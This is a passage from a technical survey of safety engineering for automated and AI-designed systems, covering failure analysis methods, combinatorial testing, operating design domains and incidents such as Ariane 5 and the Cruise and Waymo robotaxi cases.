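Human reviewers don't always do better with AI help. Broccia, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering*, had 34 students look for ambiguities and contradictions in the requirements for two video games, and the students were less accurate with ChatGPT than without it. They were novices using GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, so the result may not carry over to experienced engineers with current models.

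Krentsel and colleagues argue that reviewers who all read the same incomplete documents start from the same premises and can share the same blind spots. This objection would still apply to better reviewers. Suppose 10% of all omissions can't be spotted from the documents, and each reviewer misses 30% of the rest. Five independent reviewers would together miss only 0.2% of the omissions that can be spotted, but they would still miss about 10% of all omissions. A hundred reviewers would also miss about 10%, and copies of one language model are hardly independent.

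Giving reviewers different sources of evidence helps more than adding reviewers. One reviewer could read the maintenance records of the old bracket, another interview the mechanics who lift the engine, and a third run a fuller simulation, as Steglich did for the stent. A formal hazard analysis also helps because it prompts reviewers to consider kinds of failure that the brief may not mention.

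## Listing prohibited failures and their combinations

The safety of modern airliners depends heavily on the list of prohibited failures. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) attribute all modern aircraft failures to the work of deciding what the safety requirements should be, and report that no accident has come from a failure to check that the finished system met them. Before the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, the safety analysis had not dealt properly with a fault in a single sensor, which could make the software push the nose down.

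Engineers have several procedures for drawing up this list, and all of them take skill and experience. The list can grow as the design improves. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), by the same two researchers, gives the example of a fire suppression system, which reduces the danger from fire but adds its own possible failure to the list.

### Failure modes and fault trees

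Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the parts. Engineers list every component, write down each way it could fail, and work out the effect on the whole system. For a robot that delivers food along the pavement, one row might read "drive motor; stops turning; robot stands still". Many teams then score each row from 1 to 10 for severity (*S*), frequency of occurrence (*O*) and difficulty of detection (*D*), and start with the rows that have the highest product:

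$$\text{risk priority number} = S \times O \times D.$$

The product can rank a nuisance above a deadly failure. A fatal failure that is rare and easy to detect might score 10 × 2 × 2 = 40, while a moderate nuisance scores 5 × 5 × 5 = 125. Careful teams therefore review every severe failure, regardless of its product.

A fault tree starts from one prohibited failure and works back to its causes. At each step, the engineers ask whether any one cause would be enough (an OR gate) or several would have to coincide (an AND gate). Suppose the robot rolls in front of a car if its brake fails, or if its camera and radar both miss the car. If the brake fails on one crossing in 100,000, each sensor misses a car on one in 1,000, and these events are independent, the risk per crossing is about

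$$0.00001 + 0.001 \times 0.001 = 0.000011.$$

The brake accounts for ten-elevenths of this, so a third sensor would hardly help. The tree also shows that a broken brake can cause the accident on its own. The safety requirements for civil aircraft rule out any single fault that could lead to catastrophe.

Multiplying the two sensor figures is valid only if the sensors fail independently, and mud from a passing lorry could cover both. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes an aircraft battery whose manufacturer expected a cell to vent once in 10 million flight hours. Two of the batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. The battery fault also shut down the unit that powered the aircraft's smoke-clearing system, so the system's valves couldn't move. This was a common-cause failure, in which one event both created the danger and disabled the safeguard.

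FMEA and fault trees are mostly used to find things that break, but some accidents happen when nothing has broken. The Mars Polar Lander probably crashed in 1999 because its legs produced false sensor signals as they unfolded. The signals were expected, but the software requirements didn't mention them. The software treated them as a touchdown and shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface.

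### Four ways a command can be unsafe

Leveson and Thomas recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for accidents like this. It treats safety as a problem of control, and looks for commands that would be dangerous in particular circumstances. It has four steps:

1. List the losses that people with a stake in the system would find unacceptable, such as injury, and the hazards that could lead to them. A hazard is a state of the whole system, such as "aircraft too close together", that leads to a loss in the worst conditions.
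2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives each command and what feedback they receive.
3. Go through the commands and find the circumstances in which each would be unsafe.
4. Work out why a controller might give an unsafe command, or why a safe command might not take effect.

In step 3, the analyst considers four kinds of unsafe control action. A hazard may result from not giving the command, from giving it, from giving it too early, too late or in the wrong order, or from stopping it too soon or continuing it too long.

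Leveson and Thomas call these four kinds "provably complete". That seems right, since a controller either gives a command or doesn't, and a command it gives can be wrong in itself, in its timing or in its duration. But the proof covers only the kinds of error, so the analyst still has to think of the circumstances, and there is no complete list of those. Step 4 is open-ended too. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a more formal way to write the scenarios, partly to help beginners, who get stuck, and partly to help reviewers find gaps.

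### A delivery robot on a kerb ramp

On 21 October 2019 Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh who uses a power wheelchair, was crossing a four-lane road. A Starship Technologies delivery robot stood motionless on the kerb ramp she needed to reach the pavement. In an essay for CityLab (2019), Ackerman writes that the traffic light turned green while she was still in the road. She climbed the kerb beside the ramp, which causes a painful jolt and could have left her stuck halfway.

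In an STPA of this robot, the losses would include injury to pedestrians, and one hazard would be that the robot blocks the only step-free way off a road. The navigation software controls the motors, using a map and feedback from the cameras. One of its commands is "stop and wait".

| Kind of unsafe control action | Example for "stop and wait" |
|---|---|
| Not giving it causes a hazard | The robot rolls into the road in front of a car |
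| Giving it causes a hazard | The robot stops on the ramp while a wheelchair user is crossing towards it |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The robot stops with its front wheels already in the road |
| Stops too soon or lasts too long | The robot is still waiting on the ramp after the walk signal has started |

Step 3 could have revealed the danger, because the second row has the analyst consider when stopping would itself do harm. An FMEA would have been less likely to do so, since all the robot's parts were working and engineers often count standing still as the safe result of a fault. Even with STPA, an analyst who didn't have wheelchair users in mind might have filled the row with "stops on a tram track" and looked for no other cases. Step 1 gives some protection if the team asks a wide range of people what they could lose.

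Starship's engineers may not have overlooked the ramp. A spokesman said that the robots were meant to wait behind it and blamed a mapping error at that junction (*Pitt pauses testing of Starship robots due to safety concerns*, The Pitt News, 2019). The company had also tested the robots with disability organisations. If the spokesman's account is right, step 4 was more useful, because it involves working out how a robot with a sound rule could still stop in the wrong place, and a wrong map is one of the standard causes.

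*Starship issues new statement about food robots* (Wolfe, 2019) reports that Starship dropped its apology after viewing the robot's footage and said that Ackerman had travelled past the robot "without stopping". This is compatible with Ackerman's account of climbing the kerb in a panic. Other people had similar trouble away from crossings. The Spoon's *Starship's Robots Pulled from University of Pittsburgh After Accessibility Incident* reports that another wheelchair user said a robot had blocked her on a pavement that month. Girma (2020), who is deafblind, describes a robot that stopped about a foot from her guide dog and stayed there. TribLive reported that Starship changed its maps to leave more space at crossings, but that wouldn't help someone who meets a robot halfway along a narrow pavement.

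### Why combinations outgrow a list

The danger on the ramp required at least three conditions: a robot on the ramp, a wheelchair user in the road and a light about to change. Each is harmless on its own. Leveson and Thomas describe a similar case in Washington state, where a rental company's cars had an anti-theft device that disabled them if they moved with the engine off. Cars parked on a ferry move this way, and the ferries were stuck until tow trucks could remove the disabled cars.

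Suppose an engineer has a list of 20 conditions, each either present or absent. The number of pairs, triples and full combinations is

$$\binom{20}{2} = 190, \qquad \binom{20}{3} = 1{,}140, \qquad 2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576.$$

At a minute per simulation, all the full combinations would take two years, and a 21st condition would double that. (A permitted list would at least spare engineers from naming each bad combination.)

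Testers can get round part of the problem with a covering array, a set of tests that includes every setting of any *t* conditions. It saves work because each test checks many small combinations at once. For three conditions and *t* = 2, four tests are enough:

| Test | Rain | Dark | Ramp in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No |

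Any two columns contain all four possible combinations of settings, but the table leaves out some combinations of three settings, such as a ramp in use on a rainy night.

Eight tests can cover every pair among 20 conditions. In the first test, every condition is absent. Each condition is then present in exactly four of the other seven tests, with a different set of four for each condition (there are 35 possible sets). Any two sets of four out of seven must overlap, so any two conditions occur together in at least one test. The sets also differ, so each condition in a pair occurs without the other in at least one test.

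Larger combinations take more tests. If a coin toss decides each condition, a particular setting of three conditions turns up in one test in eight. There are 1,140 × 8 = 9,120 such settings, so *N* random tests miss, on average,

$$9{,}120 \times (7/8)^N$$

of them. At *N* = 69 this drops below one, which means that at least one set of 69 tests misses none. By the same calculation, 935 tests can cover every setting of any six conditions, fewer than one in a thousand of the full combinations.

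### How many conditions real failures need

This is useful only if real failures depend on few conditions. Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) have studied this question. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) analysed 329 error reports from a NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies. Among 109 medical device recalls, testing every pair of settings would have detected 97% of the flaws, and the most complex failure needed four conditions. In an early web browser and a web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the documented failures, and none needed more than six. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* (Kuhn, 2012) describes a typical two-condition failure, which occurred when a device's altitude setting was 0 metres and its flow was below 2.2 litres per minute.

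In *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, NIST describes tests of all four- to six-way combinations as "effectively exhaustive", but warns that they may not find every defect. Testing only pairs is often not enough. In planning software for a NASA spacecraft, pairwise tests found over 80% of some kinds of bug but only about half of the bugs in the engine and interfaces.

The limit of six may partly reflect which failures people manage to explain. The medical study started with 342 recalls, but 233 of the records had too little detail to count the conditions. A failure that needs ten conditions is hard to reproduce and could easily be among those 233. *The Relationship Between Software Bug Type and Number of Factors Involved in Failures* (Kacker, Kuhn and Ratliff, 2016) found that bugs with indirect causes, such as timing, tend to need more conditions. Tests can find these bugs only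 if the indirect factors are present during the test.

NIST extends the rule to self-driving cars in *Autonomous Systems*. It attributes one fatal crash to a combination of four factors: a white truck, a bright sky, and the truck's height and angle. The crash is weak evidence because nobody can repeat it with one factor removed to see whether all four were necessary. A 2023 comparison by Klück and colleagues, which NIST also cites, is a better test. In simulated driving, three-way tests found every type of fault on the researchers' list, while random and search-based tests sometimes missed some.

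For a part like the jet-engine bracket, the rule probably holds less well. A covering array uses a few values for each condition, and a bracket may vibrate badly only in a narrow range of engine speeds between the tested values. The array also leaves out order, but crack growth depends on the sequence of loads. Many small influences can also add up to a failure. If a part fails only when at least 18 of 20 influences are unfavourable, 935 random tests have about a 17% chance of including such a case. An engineer who knows which direction is unfavourable for each influence can find the failure with a single test that sets all 20 to their worst values.

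The NIST figures also come from systems that people designed, usually in modules that limit how many conditions can interact. Adrian Thompson's evolved circuit, which depended on analogue effects across its piece of silicon, had no such modules. A limit of six interacting conditions may be too low for machine-designed systems like this.

### Spec bugs and random mixing

A covering array combines only the conditions on somebody's list. Hollander (2025), in *Spec bugs*, is more concerned with what the list leaves out. A spec bug is his name for a requirement gap, and the robot on the ramp is one of his examples. He argues that such bugs look obvious once someone has found them, but that nobody can list them in advance. (Hollander founded Foretellix, which sells tools for testing autonomous vehicles, so he has a commercial interest in the remedy he proposes.)

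His remedy is to simulate large numbers of scenarios that mix many "risk dimensions" at random, without going deeply into any one. The dimensions include weather, road layout, the behaviour of other drivers, national traffic rules and equipment faults. Automatic checkers flag collisions and warning signs such as near misses. Engineers then review the flagged runs, decide whether each shows a fault in the vehicle or in the requirements, and run more scenarios where problems cluster.

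One of Hollander's examples is a collision between a Cruise robotaxi and a fire engine that was on the wrong side of the road and going through a red light. Few people would write that scenario by hand, but randomly combining conditions can produce it. Testers have to make rare conditions more common in tests than on real roads. If a fire engine, a driver on the wrong side and a driver ignoring a red light each appear in one run in 100, all three coincide in one run in a million. Raising each rate to one run in ten makes them coincide in one run in 1,000.

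Hollander also recommends generalising from each bug. After the incident on the ramp, a team could ask where else a stationary machine might be dangerous, and might think of self-driving cars that stand still as a tsunami approaches. Teams can also learn from other companies' accidents. GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from 'edge cases,' scientists say* describes two robots from different companies that hit bus shelters in Chicago two days apart. Any other company with a pavement robot can add bus shelters to its simulator.

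Random mixing is limited by what the simulator contains. A simulator without wheelchair users would never have shown the blocked ramp, and one with them would still have recorded a success if its checkers detected only collisions. A checker that flagged anyone who had to change course because of the robot would have been more likely to catch the problem. Hollander also mentions a military targeting device that reset its GPS coordinates after a battery change, which led soldiers to call a fatal air strike on themselves. A simulation would reveal that failure only if someone had thought to include battery changes during a mission. Hollander gives examples like these but doesn't measure how many spec bugs the method finds, so it's hard to judge how much the method adds to systematic three-way testing.

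### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that no amount of foresight can prevent every accident in some systems. These systems are complex because their parts affect one another in ways the designers didn't plan and the operators can't easily see. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that one event quickly leads to the next and there is little slack or time to step in. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so its staff can usually sort out a mix-up before it does much harm. A nuclear power station is both complex and tightly coupled, so small faults can combine unexpectedly and spread before the operators understand what is happening.

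Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the structure of the system, even if they are rare. He doubted that more safeguards would solve the problem, since each one adds parts that can interact. Better management also has limits, because operators need freedom to improvise when a system is complex and strict central procedures when it is tightly coupled, and Perrow thought an organisation couldn't fully provide both.

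Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, replied that some organisations do. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power stations that had run for years with few serious accidents. Staff follow strict routines in ordinary conditions, but in an emergency, whoever knows most about the problem makes the decisions. Staff also report small errors before these combine. Bloomfield and Rushby treat the two views as complementary.

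Much of the disagreement depends on what "unavoidable" means. If a system has a constant accident rate of *r* per year, the chance of at least one accident in *T* years is

$$1 - e^{-rT},$$

which approaches 1 for any rate above zero. At one accident per 100 years, the chance over a century is 63%. At one per million years, it is 0.01%. Perrow gives good reasons to think that *r* isn't zero, but his argument doesn't supply a value for it, and people need at least a rough value to decide whether to build the system.

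His point about coupling is still useful for machine-designed systems. An optimiser that removes spare metal, memory or time also removes the slack that keeps one fault from causing the next. This is a reason to require some slack even when nobody can name the failure it would prevent.

### Which method finds more, and what language models add

Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison, STPA found all the accident causes that older methods found and many more, at a lower cost. In some, the system had already had an accident that the analysts didn't know about, and only STPA found the cause. Those cases are a good test because the accident shows that the cause was real. But Leveson and Thomas are STPA's leading advocates, and Sardar Muhammad Sulaman and colleagues reported in 2019 that FMEA and STPA gave similar results when applied to the same collision-avoidance system for cars.

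Whether FMEA or STPA is better probably depends on the system. For a bracket used to lift an engine, FMEA suits the bracket because it gives no commands, and STPA suits the crew who do the lifting.

Language models can now do some of this work, and *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) is one of several attempts to build them into the procedure. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, used two small models on a laptop to look for situations in which a simulated robot fails at its task of visiting numbered tiles in order without hitting obstacles. One model proposes a layout of tiles and obstacles, the other criticises it, and the first revises it before the simulator runs it. If the robot does badly, the program prompts for similar layouts; otherwise it prompts for new ones. Hodge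 and colleagues report that this revealed more hazards than the baseline methods did.

One model showed confirmation bias when it criticised its own layouts, so a different model did the criticism instead. Small models tended to repeat a few themes. Models can also invent data fields that the simulator doesn't have, but a separate program catches these before the layout runs. Larger models may do better on all three problems.

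A more basic limit is that the program defines "badly" in advance, as too many crashes, too few tiles visited or a low success score. It can find new routes to those failures, but it wouldn't count a robot standing in somebody's way as a failure unless a person had first added that to the list of prohibited failures.

Language models also miss defects in written requirements and raise false alarms, as the NASA design challenge showed. An engineer can discard a false alarm after a short check, but gets no warning to check when the model misses a hazard.

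*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to hazard-analysis software that relies on a language model. The control structure includes the model, the programs that validate its output and the engineer on call. The analysis identified several ways the software could mislead its users. For example, it could email a report with unresolved validation errors, or someone could steer the results by tampering with the system description. Each hazard leads to a constraint, such as requiring the software to hold back a report until someone has resolved the errors. The analysis predicts these hazards but doesn't establish how often they occur.

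## Defining the operating domain and detecting when it is left

A team that finds a dangerous combination of conditions can redesign the system to cope with it or forbid the system to operate in it. Such prohibitions belong in the definition of the operating domain. GE's brief for the jet-engine bracket described the domain in a few words. Methods for defining a domain and detecting when it is left are most developed in automated driving, because a car meets far more conditions than a bracket does and must itself detect when they change.

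### Writing a domain for an automated vehicle

SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, calls this the operational design domain (ODD). It means the conditions that engineers designed a driving system for, including weather, place, time of day, and the kinds of road and traffic. ISO 34503 provides a common hierarchy of attributes, grouped into scenery (such as road types and junctions), environmental conditions, and dynamic elements (such as traffic and the vehicle's own speed). The writer gives each attribute a permitted range or set of values and adds exclusions. A short domain for an imaginary shuttle might look like this:

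| Attribute | Permitted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Roads | Mapped city streets | Motorways, roadworks |
| Speed | 0 to 50 km/h | Anything faster |
| Visibility | At least 25 m | Thicker fog |
| Road surface | Dry or wet | Snow, ice, standing water |

Each row looks reasonable, but together they allow a dangerous combination. A vehicle's stopping distance is roughly

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2\mu g},$$

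where *v* is the speed, *t* the reaction time, μ the friction between tyre and road, and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. With a reaction time of half a second, a shuttle at 50 km/h needs about 21 m on a dry road (μ = 0.7) and 32 m on a wet one (μ = 0.4). On a wet road in fog, it could therefore hit something before it had time to stop, even though it satisfied every row. The domain needs a further rule that the stopping distance must not exceed the visibility, which would limit the shuttle to just under 44 km/h in those conditions.

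*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) calls the attributes and their ranges the taxonomy, and the rules that connect them the ontology. The rules are harder to define, and some are almost impossible to write in advance because they depend on processes as complex as the weather. Without the rules, the domain is a box that contains every combination of permitted values. If there are 20 attributes and a team tests every combination within the middle 90% of each range, it covers only 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, of the box.

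The shuttle's table also has no row for traffic lights, so a monitor built from it would not detect that a power cut had turned them off. More careful rules for fog and rain wouldn't fix this.

An operating domain also doesn't specify what the vehicle must be able to do. In *From Operational Design Domain to Action*, Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado (2026) try to fill this gap with a list of 21 behaviours. Engineers would pair each behaviour with conditions and a measurable standard. One example is changing lanes in rain at 105 km/h while leaving a two-second gap. Thousands of miles of driving straight in the rain would be poor evidence that a vehicle can do this.

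### Two alternatives to a hand-written list

Two methods from 2026 try to build the domain with less guesswork.

| | Hand-written | Learned from data | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Expert judgement, standards | Records of past operation, ideally with forbidden examples | Expert categories, and how often each occurs |
| Construction | Ranges, exclusions and linking rules | A region around the recorded points | A probability for every combination of categories |
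| Result | Inside or outside | A score from 0 to 1 | A representative set of tests, and how many to run |
| Main blind spots | Combinations and attributes nobody considered | Unsafe habits in the records; safe conditions nobody recorded | Wrong frequencies; weak spots that an average hides |

Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, learn the domain from data. Each recorded condition becomes an anchor point with an affinity α*ᵢ*(*x*), which is 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 with distance. The affinities of all *N* anchors combine into one score for a new condition *x*:

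$$\alpha(x) = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(1-\alpha_i(x)\bigr).$$

If three nearby anchors contribute 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2, the score is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8. A condition belongs to the domain if its score reaches a threshold. To set the threshold, the engineers decide what share of ordinary conditions they will accept excluding by mistake, and check that share against records they held back. If they also have examples of forbidden conditions, the program reduces the influence of anchors near them until those examples score close to zero.

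One test of this approach used an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose true domain was already known, with about 622,000 recorded states for its vertical part and 386,000 for its horizontal part. More than 99% of the test points inside the learned domain were also inside the true one. But with a threshold meant to exclude 10% of ordinary conditions, the learned domain included only 59% of the valid points for the vertical part and 46% for the horizontal part, because the records did not cover large parts of the true domain.

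In another test, Christensen and colleagues declared one region forbidden. A convex hull, the tightest shape without dents or holes that encloses the data, wrongly accepted 55% of the points there. The learned domain accepted 4.2%, and 0.55% after it was given the forbidden examples. However, they acknowledge that the method finds where people have operated, which may not be where operation is safe. If drivers have often sped through fog on wet roads, the domain will include that combination.

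*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) adds the frequency of each condition to the definition of the domain, because measured accuracy depends on the mix of conditions tested. For example, an image classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs scores 94% on a test of 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86% on a test of 100 cats and 900 dogs. In Germany, which has about four cats for every three dogs, its accuracy is 90.7%. A covering array, which gives rare and common settings similar weight, is good for finding faults but would give the wrong failure rate here.

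To build the model, engineers divide the domain into categories, state how common each one is, and describe dependencies with simple rules, such as fewer pedestrians on rainy days. An algorithm then calculates the probability of every combination. Wiesbrock demonstrates the modelling on a railway line for driverless trains and gives a formula for the number of tests needed. If a system actually fails once in 2,000 cases, showing that it fails less than once in 1,000 takes about 31,500 random tests, with a 5% chance of error in each direction. For a limit of one failure in a million, it would take about 32 million tests, which in practice means simulation.

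An acceptable overall failure rate can still hide a dangerously high rate for one group. In one of Wiesbrock's examples, a system misses one light-skinned person in 10 billion on the tracks but one dark-skinned person in 50 million. If the two groups are equally common, the average is about one in 100 million, which might meet the requirement. Testing each group separately would reveal the difference, but someone first has to think of the group. Ideally, engineers would keep dividing categories until the failure rate was the same throughout each one, but Wiesbrock admits that this is hardly possible to do systematically. Dependencies between failures matter too. A model in which each traffic light fails independently would give a citywide power cut a probability of practically zero.

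### Noticing the edge in time

A monitor compares current conditions with the operating domain while the system runs. It has to raise the alarm before conditions reach the domain's limit, because getting to safety takes time. Suppose a shuttle can handle 20 mm of rain an hour and is 10 minutes from its depot. If the rainfall rate is increasing by 1 mm an hour every minute, the shuttle should turn back when the rate reaches 10 mm an hour.

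A score such as Christensen and colleagues' lets the vehicle respond in degrees, slowing down or alerting an operator as the score drops. This is useful because the monitor will raise false alarms. With an exclusion rate of 10%, up to one in ten ordinary conditions would count as outside the domain, and a car that stopped for all of them would be a hazard.

The limits should come from tests that continue until the system fails. Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), in *When and How Severely*, tested Alpamayo R1, an AI model that plans a car's path from camera images and explains its plan in words. They ran it on 1,996 real driving clips and repeated each clip with eight disturbances, including fog and four levels of random noise in the image. They counted a noise level as safe if the average path error was less than 15% above the error on clean images.

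Across all the clips, the safe limit was a noise level of 50. But four of the six kinds of driving with enough clips still met the standard at 70, the highest level tested, so their limits are unknown. Clips of edging past a parked car met it only up to 30, though there were just seven of them. A single limit of 50 would be stricter than necessary for some kinds of driving and perhaps too loose for those that need precise steering.

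Tests beyond the edge of the operating domain also show how badly a system fails. Priyadershi and Frtunikj sorted the cases in which a disturbance changed the model's explanation by how far the planned path had moved. At stop signals, 11.8% of these cases fell into the two groups with the largest shifts, compared with 2.9% for keeping in lane, even though the model seemed to tolerate more noise at stop signals. That higher tolerance appeared in only 56% of random resamples of the data, and path changes are only a stand-in for crashes. A domain defined only by where failures begin would leave out this difference in severity.

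When a car leaves its domain, either a human driver or the system itself takes over, which J3016 calls the fallback. The usual goal is a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, notes that despite its name, this condition isn't guaranteed under the standard to carry the lowest possible risk. A stationary machine can be dangerous, as the delivery robot on the kerb ramp was, and moving to a better stopping place can be more dangerous than staying still. Some systems, such as a rocket in flight, can't stop at all.

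### Ariane 5: a component outside its old domain

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the failure began in the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's movement and orientation. The system's design, especially its software, came almost unchanged from Ariane 4.

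One part of the software aligned the sensors before launch. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that controllers could restart an interrupted countdown quickly. Ariane 5 did not need this feature, but the engineers kept it because the software had worked well. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4, and a value related to that speed became too large to store as a 16-bit number, which has a maximum of 32,767. The engineers had identified seven variables that might cause this kind of error and protected four. They left this one unprotected because they thought it had a large safety margin, which was true for Ariane 4's flight path.

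The Ariane 5 failure began with the definition of the operating domain. The project partners had agreed to leave the rocket's trajectory out of the specification for its inertial reference unit, so nobody tested the unit on that trajectory. The inquiry board found that a ground test with simulated flight signals would have exposed the fault.

The software detected the error, but the specified response was disastrous. The processor had to shut down after any such error, on the assumption that the cause would be a random hardware fault and the backup would take over. The backup ran the same software and had failed a fraction of a second earlier, making this a common-cause failure. The main computer then treated the unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the nozzles to full deflection.

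The alignment result was useless after lift-off, so the unit could have ignored the error and continued. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board recommended that sensors never stop sending their best estimates, that specifications include the trajectory, and that engineers list every assumption the software makes about the values it will receive. It also asked for a declaration of limits for every mission-critical device, which would have let someone compare the old unit's limits with the new flight path before launch.

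### The Cruise crash: pulling over when the car should have stayed put

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. Koopman reconstructed what followed from two investigations that Cruise commissioned. The driverless car braked too late, hit her at 18.6 mph and ran over her. It stopped for about one-twentieth of a second, then set off again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

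Nothing in Koopman's account suggests that the car had left its listed domain. It was driving below the speed limit on an ordinary city street, with no reported weather problems. Yet its detection failed both before and after the impact. The car had tracked the woman and the other vehicle on paths that could meet, but its software didn't account for a possible collision between them. Braking as soon as she entered the car's lane would have avoided contact. After the impact, the software classified the crash as a collision from the side, although a camera showed her legs throughout. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the car also failed to detect that it was already in the lane next to the kerb.

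The car's response made its detection errors much more harmful. It pulled over to clear the lane, which is sensible after a scrape, before anyone could check what was underneath it. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already moving. It might have continued for up to 100 feet if it hadn't detected that a wheel was slipping against her body. Koopman suggests that earlier criticism of Cruise cars for blocking traffic may have encouraged a design that was quick to pull over. Cruise later recalled the software in 950 vehicles, telling the US road-safety regulator NHTSA that they might pull over after a crash when they should stay where they were.

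Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for remote staff after any collision, and that it never move until it has located everyone nearby, including anyone underneath it. That seems right for collisions, but waiting for a person creates its own problems as a general rule for difficult situations.

### The San Francisco power cut: waiting for help

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes a power cut on 20 December 2025 that affected nearly a third of San Francisco. Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing.

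Waymo's cars had a rule to treat a junction with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) explains that a car would sometimes also ask a person to confirm that it was safe to proceed. On the day of the power failure, the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions, but so many cars asked for confirmation at once that the requests backed up.

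The delay can grow quickly. Suppose the staff can answer 200 requests a minute and the cars send 250. After an hour, 3,000 requests are waiting, and a new one takes 15 minutes to reach the front of the queue. A blog post from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society reports that some stopped taxis blocked others. Staff may therefore have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as a separate problem.

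Detection seems to have worked, since the cars recognised the dark traffic lights. The operating domain covered one dark junction but apparently not hundreds at once, a fleet-wide condition that no single car can observe. The response failed because every car relied on the same group of people, whose workload rose with the number of cars in trouble. Waymo said the outage had exposed limits in procedures from its early deployment, according to IoT Insider.

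Waymo eventually told the cars to pull over and brought them back to its depots in waves, as Smart Cities Dive reports. It also planned a software update to let them cross dark junctions "more decisively". The update should shorten the queue, but it would also mean fewer human checks on decisions that may be wrong.

Fleet operators can also suspend service before conditions fall outside the operating domain. A forecast gives them hours of warning, whereas a car's sensors may give only seconds. On 18 November 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reported that several Waymo cars had caused traffic jams because they couldn't get through flooded streets. Five days later, Waymo suspended its whole San Francisco service ahead of further storms (Barmann, 2026, *Monday Morning Headlines*). *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues,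 2025) argues that developers must be able to ground a fleet in severe cases.

Regulators can also narrow an operating domain. The same month, California ordered Waymo to stop driving on the state's freeways. According to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026), the company linked the order to encounters with construction zones on Highway 101.

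### Operating domains for general AI systems

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) proposed defining operating domains for general AI systems such as language models, because nobody can assess such a system for every task people might give it. Similarly, aviation regulators certify a specific aircraft design against the requirements for its type, rather than certifying vehicles in general.

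Khlaaf proposes that an organisation state the field of use, the people involved, the points where data enter and leave the system, the protected groups it might harm, and the assets at risk. The organisation would then assess the risks of each intended use separately. Khlaaf does not settle how to estimate the likelihood of each harm, so the domain gives assessors a list of situations to examine but no failure rates.

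Defining the operating domain by listing permitted conditions suits a company that controls how its staff use a model. A manufacturer could restrict a design agent to titanium brackets under static loads, within a stated temperature range, with an engineer approving each result. Software or a person can check all of these conditions, and a request for a stent would clearly fall outside the domain.

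A public assistant's operating domain is much harder to define. Khlaaf's starting list has 17 fields of use and 19 protected characteristics, which already make 323 pairs. Conditions are also harder to detect than for a car. A car can use a thermometer to detect possible ice, but the purpose of a request may not appear in its text. Someone who asks how thick the wall of a pressure vessel should be might be doing homework or about to build one, and a user who knows that the provider forbids safety-critical work can leave out the purpose. The model also can't always rely on what people tell it about its surroundings. In some 2026 security tests, models were wrongly told that real computer systems were simulated.

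A provider could still publish the uses it has assessed and describe all others as untested. This would be much like the declaration of limits that the Ariane inquiry wanted, and it would help companies that build the model into their products. It would do less for the public, because an unenforceable rule against safety-critical use mostly shifts blame to the user. A domain narrow enough to enforce would exclude many of the tasks people want a general-purpose model for.

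## Materials, manufacturing limits and degradation

An operating domain covers the conditions around a system, but the system itself also changes. No factory reproduces a drawing exactly, and most materials weaken with use. In the simulations of the jet-engine bracket and the magnesium stent, however, each part matched its design file exactly and did not weaken.

### How manufacturing limits enter a design

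Engineers usually specify manufacturing limits in design software as a few numbers for each process. Chahid, Aretos and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring generative design AI tools for astronomical instrumentation*, used a commercial program to redesign the aluminium frame of a small satellite that carries a folding telescope. They asked for the stiffest frame under 1.5 kg and entered limits for three ways of making it.

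| Process | Limits entered | Why the limits matter |
|---|---|---|
| 3D printing | Overhang angle of 45 degrees; material at least 5 mm thick | Shallower overhangs need temporary supports |
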